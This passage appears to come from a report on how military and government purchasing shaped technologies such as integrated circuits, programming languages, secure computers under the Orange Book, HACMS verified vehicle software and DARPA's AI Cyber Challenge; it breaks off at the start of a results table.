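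Actual prices did fall quickly. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) listed a simple Fairchild logic chip at 99 cents. The chips in the first Apollo computer had cost $20 to $30, but they were different chips and had to pass unusually strict tests, so the prices are only loosely comparable. Prices kept falling after the years of military buying. Slomovic reports that in the 1970s the price per bit of one kind of memory chip fell by 32 per cent with each doubling of output.

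The formula attributes all this to production, but some of the improvement at Fairchild came from a technique that others had invented for transistors. Large orders gave the company an urgent reason to adopt it. Without it, the same orders might have produced mostly defective chips. A funder who buys large quantities of a technology that nobody knows how to improve may barely lower its cost.

### New companies and second suppliers

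In the late 1950s the federal government paid for nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research, chiefly at established electronics companies. Newcomers such as Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Transitron had only 22 per cent of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. Those sales include commercial ones, so the figure doesn't show how much of the newcomers' success came from military orders. But Mowery says military purchasing contracts often went to new companies, and considers these contracts at least as important as research funding in shaping the industry.

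Untried companies did better in sales than in research contracts, perhaps because a buyer can test a finished chip, while an official awarding a research contract has to judge who will do good work and is reassured by a long record. The established companies may still have done research that helped everyone.

Western European defence ministries gave most of their research money and orders to their usual suppliers. Europe also had chips for military use, including a family that the British company Ferranti developed for Royal Navy systems in 1961. America's greater openness to new companies may help explain why its industry pulled ahead, but this comparison can't separate that openness from other causes. The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, points out that American research support was much larger, that Britain was retreating from missile and space programmes while the United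 States was expanding them, and that American contracts put more weight on development.

Buying from a new company was risky because it might fail or fall behind schedule and delay a whole weapon. The US military therefore required a *second source*, a rival American supplier that could make a chip with identical electrical behaviour. To meet this rule, companies shared designs and taught each other enough of their manufacturing process to make the copies match.

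This help mattered because chips were hard to copy. In late 1962 Hall ordered Apollo chips from Motorola, Signetics, Texas Instruments, Transitron and Westinghouse, and only Transitron delivered on time. Production knowledge spread faster when a supplier had to hand it over to get the contract than it would have through job changes and trial and error.

Antitrust law opened the industry further. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had invented the transistor in 1947, and AT&T held the strongest patents in the field. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, and while the suit was pending, the company had reason to avoid high prices and licence fees that would draw attention to its market power. In 1951 Bell Laboratories explained the transistor to about 300 people from industry, the military and universities, and the armed forces paid to distribute 3,000 copies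 of the proceedings. A 1952 meeting on production methods was open to companies that had paid a $25,000 licence fee, though much of what they learned was soon out of date.

AT&T settled the suit in 1956 through a consent decree. It limited its business to telecommunications and licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, asking for access to the licensees' patents in return. This kept the company with the strongest patents out of the commercial chip market and let its competitors use its inventions.

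As with the first computers, military money made up for some of the lost patent protection, because companies could charge high prices for early chips before their rivals caught up. Second sourcing also made a chip safer to design into a product, because the customer did not depend on a single supplier. Commercial customers could benefit from the military's second source without having paid for it.

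### The government's falling share

The government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962, and a tenth of them by value in 1978. Two series of figures trace the decline:

| Year | US sales ($ million) | Government share, Mowery | Government share, History of Computer Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | | 85% |
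| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | | 37% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | |

Both series put total sales in 1965 at $79 million, but one gives the government share as 72 per cent and the other as 55 per cent, so they must classify about $13 million of chips differently. The higher figure counts chips for equipment that went to federal agencies, including NASA. The lower figure comes from a table that divides sales between government, computers, industry and consumers. A chip in a military computer could count as government in one series and as computers in the other, but neither source explains the gap. By the end of the decade the two series nearly agree.

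In Mowery's figures, government purchases of integrated circuits rose roughly fiftyfold, from $4 million in 1962 to about $208 million in 1978, while total sales rose more than five hundredfold. By 1978, a supplier could therefore lose the government's orders and keep most of its business.

Individual transistors and other simple devices had many civilian uses from the start. In Slomovic's figures for all semiconductors from 1955 to 1977, the government's share peaked at 48 per cent in 1960. Integrated circuits were unusual because the government was almost the only customer for a year or two, which is also when its purchases had the most effect on cost. Orders worth one or two million dollars would have been a large part of all production in 1962 but a negligible part in 1978.

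Commercial chipmakers also had reasons to avoid military work. According to Slomovic, military chips had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and pass a strict reliability programme, and the maker had to keep supplying the same chip for the life of a weapon, long after commercial customers had moved on to newer ones. Companies built their businesses around these requirements when they applied to most of their sales, but came to see them as a distraction from better customers once they applied to only a tenth.

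By the 1970s military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, though they could survive harsher conditions. The government's share of chip sales has since become very small. In 2019 semiconductor sales for government use were $5.2 billion, compared with $117.3 billion for computers and $136 billion for communications, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2020 SIA State of the Industry Report* (2020). Kreps contrasts this history with today's most capable AI models, which private companies developed mainly without defence orders, so the government came to them as a customer and never had the position it held in the chip market in 1962.

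### Trying to buy back influence

The Defense Department responded to its falling share with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which began around 1980. The programme paid teams of chipmakers, equipment makers and weapons contractors to develop fast chips for military use. The department preferred to give the contracts to companies that built whole weapons systems because it thought they were more likely to use the chips. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million.

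Mowery says that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives because the government had limited influence in a market that commercial products now dominated. Slomovic, writing before the programme ended, reported that its first phase had met its goal of a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the day. Carlson, in *With All Due Respect, It's the Process, Stupid*, defends the programme, citing its own final report on the value of its design tools and of a language for describing hardware. Both accounts are compatible with Mowery's judgement, because good chips and design software would not by themselves bring commercial manufacturers back to military work.

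Slomovic also found that companies outside VHSIC were developing similar chips on more relaxed schedules. At best, the Defense Department was paying to get some of the technology sooner. A Defense Department panel, the Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), complained that VHSIC had left almost no department money for other silicon research during the 1980s, and that support for the field nearly stopped when the programme ended.

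In 1987 the government tried supporting the commercial industry directly. Fourteen companies with more than 80 per cent of US chip production capacity founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, to improve their manufacturing in response to Japanese competition. The federal government paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. Supporters of the funding argued that the armed forces needed a healthy domestic chip industry and that military orders alone could no longer sustain one.

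SEMATECH's founders planned to share sensitive manufacturing knowledge, but they were competitors and never did. In the 1960s the military could make suppliers teach each other as a condition of an order. SEMATECH could offer research money but no comparable orders, and it turned to helping chipmakers work with the companies that supplied their machinery. This worked better, although members did not always buy the machines SEMATECH had helped develop.

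Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American companies regained the lead in chip sales in 1992, despite a 1987 government projection that they would fall further behind. Mowery is cautious about crediting SEMATECH, because much of the recovery reflected the decline of Japanese companies and the growth of chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, which bought American equipment. He sees better evidence of SEMATECH's value in its members' willingness to keep paying for its research after federal funding ended.

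Programming languages offer a closer comparison, because the Defense Department tried much the same policy with them twice. Around 1960, it sponsored the development of COBOL, a language for business programs. It then required that the general-purpose computers it bought be able to run COBOL, and that contractors use the language for its business software. The department bought so much custom software that suppliers had to learn COBOL, and the language spread quickly through commercial computing.

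In 1984 the department introduced Ada, a programming language it wanted contractors to use in all defence systems. Its supporters hoped that commercial developers would also adopt Ada and write programs that both civilian and military customers could use, but few did. The department's software purchases grew more than thirtyfold between 1964 and 1990, after adjusting for inflation, but by the early 1990s they accounted for a declining share of the industry's revenue.

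Besides share of demand, Ada and COBOL differed in how much existing software they had to replace. COBOL appeared when there was much less of it, but by the time Ada arrived, the armed forces had an enormous stock of software in other languages that was difficult to convert. This explains why the Defense Department had trouble adopting Ada for its own systems. It explains less well why commercial developers were indifferent, since they had no old weapons software to convert and could make a good living without selling to the military.

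## Would these technologies have come anyway, and how much did others gain from the military spending?

Somebody would very probably have invented the integrated circuit without military money, since Kilby and Noyce invented it separately within a year of each other. But nobody can tell from the history of chips how many years military orders saved, because there is no 1960s without Apollo and Minuteman to compare it with.

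Success stories are also a selected sample. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) acknowledges that it argues from "select examples". It lists nine, including the internet, relational databases and SAGE, and notes that university researchers took part in all of them. A reader cannot tell whether university research made success more likely without a matching list of technologies that failed or that companies developed alone. A full accounting would be hard to produce because much of the output of research is knowledge or trained people, sales may follow decades later, and even a failed project can teach something useful.

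Economists have instead compared industries, firms or places that received more public money with others that received less. These comparisons can estimate the average effect of extra money, but they can't show whether a particular invention would have appeared anyway. Public money may lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, produce knowledge that other people use, and help the economy produce more from the same labour and capital. The first effect doesn't guarantee the other two, since a company may spend more on research that only the government wants.

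The main difficulty is that governments choose whom to fund. Their money will look more effective than it is if they favour industries that are already growing, and less effective if they support struggling ones.

### Did companies spend more of their own money?

Public spending on research *crowds out* private spending when it leads companies to spend less on their own research. This can happen if engineers are scarce and the government hires them away from commercial projects. Public spending *crowds in* private spending when it leads companies to spend more, for example because a laboratory built for a government project also makes a commercial project affordable.

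Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for these effects in 26 industries across 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. To get around the problem that governments choose whom to fund, they predicted each industry's defence research money by dividing each country's total defence research budget among industries in proportions based on American and French data. The totals mostly follow wars and politics. In the United States they rose under Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after September 2001. Aerospace gets a large part of any increase and textiles very little, whatever is happening in either industry at the time.

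Moretti and colleagues estimated that when government funding for research in an industry rises by 10 per cent, companies in that industry increase their own research spending by about 5 per cent the following year. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 9 per cent. The journal version of their paper reports an average of 5 to 6 per cent.

What this means in dollars depends on how much each side was already spending:

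extra private research per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

At the average values in the data, an extra public dollar for research leads to about $6 of private research. In American aerospace in 2002, however, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and the government spent $4.3 billion, so the same calculation gives only 64 cents. The $6 figure is therefore a poor guide to the industries that defence spending mainly supports, where the government already pays for much of the research.

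Moretti and colleagues also followed about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, comparing each firm with itself before and after it received government research money. They estimated that an extra euro of this money led a firm to spend about 85 cents more of its own on research, but the estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

A war that raises research budgets may also lead companies to expect more weapons orders, and that expectation alone might make them do more research. The three economists tested for this and found that military wages and purchases other than research did not predict private research spending. They still could not rule out some effect of expected orders, and they warned that they had not compared defence research with other kinds of public research.

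### The promise of a later order

Some companies invest in research because they hope for a government order. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lunar lander, under a $2.9 billion contract. Its rival Blue Origin then offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, use this case to illustrate "guaranteed demand", where a company that does well in a government research contract can often expect the production contract without competing for it. The average contractor in their sample received $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in later purchases.

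Researchers matched $5.9 trillion of American federal contracts to 4,520 companies listed on the stock market. To isolate the effect of the contracts, they used changes in funding that individual companies did not cause, such as windfalls in agency budgets. An extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research. The company also published 3 per cent more scientific papers and employed 10 per cent more renowned scientists, but did not obtain more patents.

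The evidence is weakest for the promise of later purchases. Research contracts do not state this promise, and Belenzon and Cioaca could not link each contract to the purchases that followed, so they inferred the promise from where the effect was strongest. The final version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), uses a smaller set of contracts, worth $4.2 trillion, and finds the effect mainly in large companies that both develop and manufacture products. The effect has weakened over time as the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts.

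Investors also seem to expect later orders. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) measured how share prices moved when the government announced a research contract. The average rise implied that a contract was worth 19 times the revenue it could bring in directly, with most of this value going to large companies. But this is the value to shareholders, and part of it may come from facing no competitors for the production contract, which is a cost to the taxpayer.

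Belenzon and Cioaca report that an older study, Lichtenberg (1988), followed 169 contractors from 1979 to 1984 and found that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts, whether for research or anything else, raised company research spending by 54 cents. A related paper, *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, estimates that about 30 per cent of private industrial research in the United States in 1984 was related to government procurement. Companies did some of this research to show that they could build a major weapons system.

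These results seem to conflict with the finding by Moretti and colleagues that purchases other than research had no effect. Both can be true if companies respond only to orders that research can help them win. A manufacturer might open a laboratory to compete for a new missile contract, but it has little reason to do so for a larger order of an existing truck. If so, some of the increase in companies' own research that Moretti and colleagues attribute to research money may come from the orders that companies expect to follow it.

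This also limits what we can conclude from crowding in. If five companies each spend $50 million on research to win one missile contract, private research spending rises by $250 million, but the four that lose may gain little from their work.

### When the military lets companies propose the idea

The evidence on small companies is mixed. According to Belenzon and Cioaca, Wallsten (2000) found that awards from the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme displaced the companies' own research spending. A later study of the programme at the Air Force suggests that the outcome depends on what the government asks for.

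The Air Force had traditionally used the programme to solve narrowly defined problems, such as replacing silver paint on aircraft with a cheaper conductive coating. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the firms ranked above a cutoff won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The study followed the firms until early 2023.

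| Outcome after applying | Approximate average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside the programme | 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 percentage points |
| At least one patent | 11% | +8.9 percentage points |
| At least one highly original patent | 4% | +7 percentage points |

Winning a conventional award improved none of these outcomes. It only made a firm more likely to win another award from the same programme.

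Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, which could explain their better results. But open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patenting when the topic was less specific. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose an idea mattered apart from which firms applied, and both fit Nelson's evidence on military aircraft engines.

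The study covers one agency, a few years and firms near the cutoff. It can't show whether the venture capital was new investment or money that would otherwise have gone to another start-up. The awards were research contracts, but their value depended partly on the prospect of sales, because a winning firm could tell investors that a very large customer was interested.

### Who else used the knowledge?

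During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) led the largest surge of public research in American history. It signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, with companies and universities. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces what happened afterwards in the places that did this work.

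They compared patenting in each technology in each county from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, patenting grew at similar rates where OSRD would later fund much work and where it would fund little. Afterwards it grew faster where OSRD had funded more. When OSRD had funded twice the share of a county's wartime patents in a technology, the county was producing 20 per cent more patents in that technology by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back when it ended, but by 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level.

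The wartime contractors account for little of this growth. Much of it came from firms that moved in or started up later, and new companies also appeared in related industries. This is better evidence of spillovers than a rise in the contractors' own research would be, because OSRD had not paid the people who gained.

OSRD wanted contractors who could deliver quickly, so it may have picked places that were about to grow anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects to win the war, without much thought for later civilian demand, and that the similar growth rates before 1940 count against the objection. A harder problem is that inventors can move. If an engineer left Ohio for Massachusetts, the gap between the two places widened with no gain to the country. Gross and Sampat accept that they measured the gap between places and not the national effect. They found that American patenting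 pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, but Britain and France, the other countries in their data, had suffered far more damage in the war. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they also warn against generalising too far from the wartime programme.

Knowledge also spreads between countries. Moretti and colleagues found that when one government spends more on research in an industry, companies in the same industry in similar countries usually spend more too. A 10 per cent rise in government research spending abroad increased private research at home by 1.5 to 9 per cent, depending on how they measured similarity. Private research abroad had no such effect, and in some comparisons it discouraged research by companies at home. They suggest the difference may arise because governments fund more basic work or require contractors to publish their results.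 Their estimates assume that foreign governments' decisions are unrelated to conditions at home, which is doubtful when countries respond to the same events.

Within the United States, rivals also learn from contractors. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) found that research contracts increased the number of scientific papers that a company's competitors later cited in their own patents. Civilian research grants can have a similar effect. Belenzon and Cioaca cite a finding by Azoulay and colleagues (2019) that an additional $10 million in National Institutes of Health grants, which go mostly to universities and hospitals, led to 2.3 more patents by drug companies in the same area of research.

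### Facial recognition in China

In the closest case from AI, Chinese police and other public security agencies bought facial-recognition software from private firms. Some contracts also gave the firm access to surveillance video that it could use to train its systems. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares contracts from agencies that could collect a lot of video with contracts from agencies that could collect little. Firms with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Since both groups had a government customer, the difference suggests that the data helped, not just the money.

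The same economists and Andrew Kao examined why local governments bought the software. *AI-tocracy* (2023) reports that purchases rose after political unrest and reduced later unrest. Firms that won contracts developed more products for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not noticeably suffer.

This is stronger evidence that government work helped the contractor's own commercial business than that it helped other firms, because a firm can reuse its data and trained software without sharing them. The number of software products is a poor measure of their quality, and it leaves out the harm to people whose protests the police used the software to suppress.

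### Did productivity rise?

More private research and patenting may not make the economy more productive. Moretti and colleagues measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. They estimated that raising defence research by one percentage point of an industry's output would increase annual productivity growth from 0.98 to 1.06 per cent.

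That would be a very large increase in spending for a modest gain, since total American defence research averaged 0.58 per cent of national income in their data. If an economy permanently spent an extra 1 per cent of its output on defence research and the estimate held, output would take about twelve years to rise by 1 per cent. The yearly gain would then roughly match the yearly public cost. This simple calculation ignores the extra private research, the effect of higher taxes and the value of the weapons themselves.

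The estimate is also fragile. When demand for weapons rises, their prices can rise too, which makes the industry look more productive than it is. The economists adjusted for prices in each industry, but such adjustments are imperfect. In the French data, they could not isolate the effect of defence money on productivity.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied major changes in research funding at five American federal agencies since the Second World War, selecting those that did not respond to the state of the economy. They found that increases in non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of more than 100 per cent. They found little evidence of a similar gain from defence research. The exact return is much less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of research, because they had a limited number of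 large budget changes to study and had to trace the effects over many years.

The space programme offers a test between the two, since NASA was a civilian agency that bought much the same technology as the armed forces. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used the rivalry with Soviet space technology to identify research spending that local industry had not attracted. They found that NASA's contractors increased manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. In 2023 Gross and Sampat described an earlier version as showing a large effect for each dollar spent, but Kantor and Whalley conclude in the published version that the local effects were about the size one would expect from other government spending.

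### What military demand took from other uses

Scientists working on a missile cannot work on a civilian product at the same time. If the supply of scientists is fixed, extra public money may only raise their salaries. Moretti and colleagues found that public funding was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their pay, but when they tried to isolate the effect of defence money, most of the results were too imprecise to use. They suggest that the extra workers may have come from other industries or countries. If so, a comparison between industries would count the gain in aerospace but miss part of the loss elsewhere, and would overstate crowding in for the economy as a whole.

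Secrecy also limits what others can learn, and most of these studies are poorly suited to measuring this effect. The small-business programme that Howell and colleagues examined has no classified projects, and patent records contain only what inventors eventually made public. Both studies therefore mostly describe open military research, where spillovers should be largest.

The armed forces also influence which technologies get developed. Radar accounted for only 0.2 per cent of American patents in the late 1930s but 6.6 per cent of OSRD's, the largest share of any class. Gross and Sampat found that the war permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications. Those fields have had enormous civilian uses, but nobody knows what the same people would have invented otherwise.

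Nuclear power is the best-known case in which military needs may have led civilian industry to a worse technology. In the 1950s, some reactor designs used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, while others used heavy water (in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind) or ordinary "light" water. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, chose light water, and paid for years of development. The first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a design adapted from a naval reactor.

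Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this head start decided the civilian market. Each light-water reactor moved manufacturers down the learning curve, as early orders had done for chips, and made the next reactor less risky. Light-water reactors were well established by the time the alternatives were ready to compete, although many engineers considered other designs better for generating electricity.

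Cowan's account is persuasive about why light-water reactors won, but less conclusive about whether they were the wrong choice. Canada continued with heavy water, while France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers, so nobody knows what they would have cost after the same amount of practice. A private company with a large early order could also have locked the industry into one design, but the Navy had no reason to consider which reactor would produce the cheapest electricity thirty years later.

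## Has a government customer ever created a market for secure or safe technology?

Security is harder for a customer to check than the weight or failure rate of early chips, because a computer that can leak secrets may work normally until somebody attacks it. The US Defense Department still tried to create a commercial market for secure computers in the 1980s, and it has since paid for secure software in other ways.

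Four factors help explain how such attempts turn out: whether the buyer needed the quality for its own work, whether anyone could measure it, whether the buyer kept its promise to buy, and whether other customers followed. All four conditions were broadly met for the chips in Apollo and Minuteman.

### Why the military wanted secure computers

By the late 1960s, military agencies were moving from computers that ran batches of jobs in locked vaults to machines that many people used at once from terminals. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) describes the problem this caused for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally had to plan secret ones on a computer that people without clearance also used. In 1970 an expert panel told the Defense Department that existing technology could not protect secrets on such a machine,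 and that ordinary commercial software would probably lack the necessary controls. A second panel estimated in 1972 that doing without secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

The armed forces wanted computers that enforced the classification system automatically. A program working at the Secret level could not read a Top Secret file, and a program that had read Top Secret information could not write it into a Secret file. The second rule was meant to stop a malicious program from copying secrets to where people without clearance could read them. These *mandatory* controls applied to everyone, whereas ordinary systems had at most *discretionary* controls, which let users decide who could see their files.

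The Air Force first tried to pay for such a system itself. Its Project Guardian was meant to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, around a security kernel. The kernel would be a core of software small enough for experts to check completely. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the project's funding collapsed in 1976. ARPA kept the research going, but it paid government contractors, who did not sell computers to ordinary customers.

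In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, changed the department's approach so that it would publish security criteria and test commercial products against them. Computer makers would pay for development in the hope of selling the products. This was a form of demand pull, but the department made no binding promise to buy anything.

### The Orange Book's classes

In 1981 the department set up a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. NIST (1985), the government's standards institute, dates the final version to December 1985. The criteria ranked systems in seven classes, and an early draft and a 1982 speech gave examples of what might qualify for each:

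| Class | Main requirement | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Any unevaluated product |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | Unix and most other mature commercial systems |
| C2 | Finer control of access, with records of what users do | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory controls | A Honeywell system modified for the military |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | Multics, as modified for the Air Force |
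| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | The unfinished Project Guardian version of Multics |
| A1 | Formal proof, using approved software tools, that the design fits the model | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications computer |

The higher classes required more *assurance*, which is evidence from testing, audit or proof that a system meets a stated requirement. Even A1 required proof only of the design, because proving that the code followed the design was too difficult for programs of this size. The centre had planned a further class, A2, that would have required proof of the code too.

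The centre expected companies to get their existing products rated C2 quickly, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build new systems for the higher classes. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed that commercial customers would want mandatory controls too, so military demand would only have to start the market.

### Slow evaluations and few customers

The centre removed the examples from the criteria before publication, and evaluators who had not written the criteria had to work out what they meant. IBM's RACF, one of the add-ons in the C2 row, received only a C1 rating in 1984. It did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from a deleted one, and IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the system too much. A competing product included the fix and received a C2 rating.

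Other disputes were about wording. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2 products, so companies hired people to write documents that their programmers did not use.

Evaluation for A1, the highest rating, was particularly slow. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Of these, 61 were at B1 or below and only 4 were at A1.

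Passing the evaluation did not guarantee sales. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and the company settled for B3.

Digital Equipment, then a leading maker of minicomputers, abandoned a security kernel for its VAX computers before it received a rating. The company began planning the kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The programmers kept their development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network. Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. The product also lacked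 a connection to Ethernet, the standard office network, and export controls threatened sales even to NATO allies.

Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the responsible manager, concluded that sales would never repay the cost of fixing these problems, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. His history therefore explains his own decision, but Honeywell's sales suggest he was right about the market.

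### Did the agencies keep their promise?

Agencies often asked for more security than they bought. One participant in the market recalled requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which the agencies then waived or weakened. Smith (2001) reports in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that most companies selling systems with mandatory controls stopped at the B1 security rating, even though Defense Department guidance did not recommend B1 for handling several levels of classified information at once.

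The agencies had good reason to compromise on security. A highly secure computer took years to develop and evaluate, so it was expensive and out of date when it arrived. When agencies bought newer, cheaper and less secure machines instead, the secure ones had fewer sales over which to spread their costs and became even more expensive. Early chip orders had done the opposite by spreading costs over more sales. In 1991 the National Academies reported that high development costs and an apparently small market made secure products a significant commercial risk for sellers.

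The government did strengthen its promise for the lower grade, C2. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies completed 20 evaluations across all classes in the scheme's first seven years and 17 in 1994 alone. Most vendors had their standard operating systems rated C2, so agencies could hardly avoid buying a rated product. The policy succeeded because it required features that companies could add to products they already sold.

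Those features did not necessarily make computers safe from attack. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were aimed at standalone machines. Computers, however, were increasingly connected to networks. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a standalone computer with its floppy disk drive disabled. By the late 1990s researchers were publishing flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 those running the American successor to the scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

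Commercial customers never wanted the mandatory controls. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than about the military's levels of secrecy. Some military users struggled with the controls too. A Navy experiment found that an e-mail system built on the strict classification rules was almost unusable, and allowing exceptions undermined the mathematical argument that the rules kept a system secure.

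Lipner thinks the costs of the Orange Book outweighed its benefits because government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. He gives it some credit for the ordinary access controls that are now common, but doesn't know whether companies would have added them anyway.

### What the proofs cost

The NSA's centre also paid for secure technology directly. In 1987 it gave Honeywell a contract for a system called LOCK, which was meant to meet or exceed the A1 standard. The work had cost about $23 million by 1992, and the team kept detailed records of its hours. Formal specification and proof took 37,581 hours, which added 58 per cent to the 64,448 hours spent writing and testing the security-critical software. The team assured the encryption software separately, using detailed analysis of its requirements and design instead of formal proof. Together, the two kinds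 of assurance added 26 per cent to the whole software effort.

The completed system ran about 97 per cent as fast as an ordinary computer of the same type, so customers would have lost little performance. The proof work found 68 per cent of the flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But in the product that followed, only 14 per cent of all the flaws detected were of a kind that formal methods could catch. Smith concludes that the value of such proofs depends on how many of a system's essential properties the mathematical model covers.

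That product was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed e-mail between networks at different security levels. It cost another $9 million and went into service in 1994, and various military and government sites used it. Its design also became the basis of Sidewinder, a commercial firewall (software that controls traffic between a private network and the internet). Companies wanted the design to protect their internet connections, although they had shown little interest in A1 computers. The government had already paid for the research, so firewall sales did not have to recover the full cost of that research.

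### Helicopters that resist hackers

DARPA returned to the problem with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran for four and a half years in the 2010s. To protect the computers in vehicles, the programme used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification says. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

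Proving all of a helicopter's software correct would have been impractical. Kathleen Fisher, a former HACMS manager, told Big Think that programmers instead verify a thin base layer and run ordinary software on top of it, having proved that a fault or a hacker in the ordinary software cannot affect the rest of the system. The best-known such base is seL4, a small open-source kernel. Its designers proved that the code itself meets its specification, which the Orange Book had never required. The proof rules out several common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

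DARPA also hired a red team to attack the vehicles. According to its final report (2017), the team tested both the original and the secured versions and looked for realistic attacks that the defenders should prevent. Big Think reports that the new software defended the Little Bird against the team. Roger Schell, who led much of the Air Force's early security research, had warned in the 1970s that surviving such a test might only mean that the attackers lacked skill or imagination. His warning applied less to HACMS than to most projects because its proofs covered whole classes of attack, whether or not the testers thought of them, though a proof covers only the properties in its specification.

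The method also worked on existing vehicles. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher reports that researchers tried it on other vehicles with outside partners in the programme's last phase. Congress then directed the Defense Department to study HACMS tools, a much weaker step than requiring it to buy them. DARPA has continued to fund research on these methods, and the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists later DARPA programmes to secure large older software systems and to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

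Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes the view that such methods took far too long and required a PhD to use, a long-standing obstacle that these programmes address. Some companies now use formal methods without a military order. Byron Cook, for instance, has led formal verification work for Amazon's cloud business, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. A single flaw in a cloud service could affect many paying customers, so Amazon has its own reasons to prevent security failures, and its interest can't be credited to HACMS.

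### Prizes for software that repairs itself

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered prizes for finished systems. Over two years, teams built AI systems that found and repaired security flaws in open-source software without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and fixing it correctly, and for speed and accuracy.

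The organisers could score the entries because they had planted flaws in the software themselves. In the 2024 semifinal, the teams found 22 planted flaws and fixed 15 of them, as DARPA (2024) reported. Of the 42 teams that took part, seven reached the final, where they searched 54 million lines of code, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The results, announced in August 2025, were as follows:

| | Found | Fixed |
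|---|---|---|
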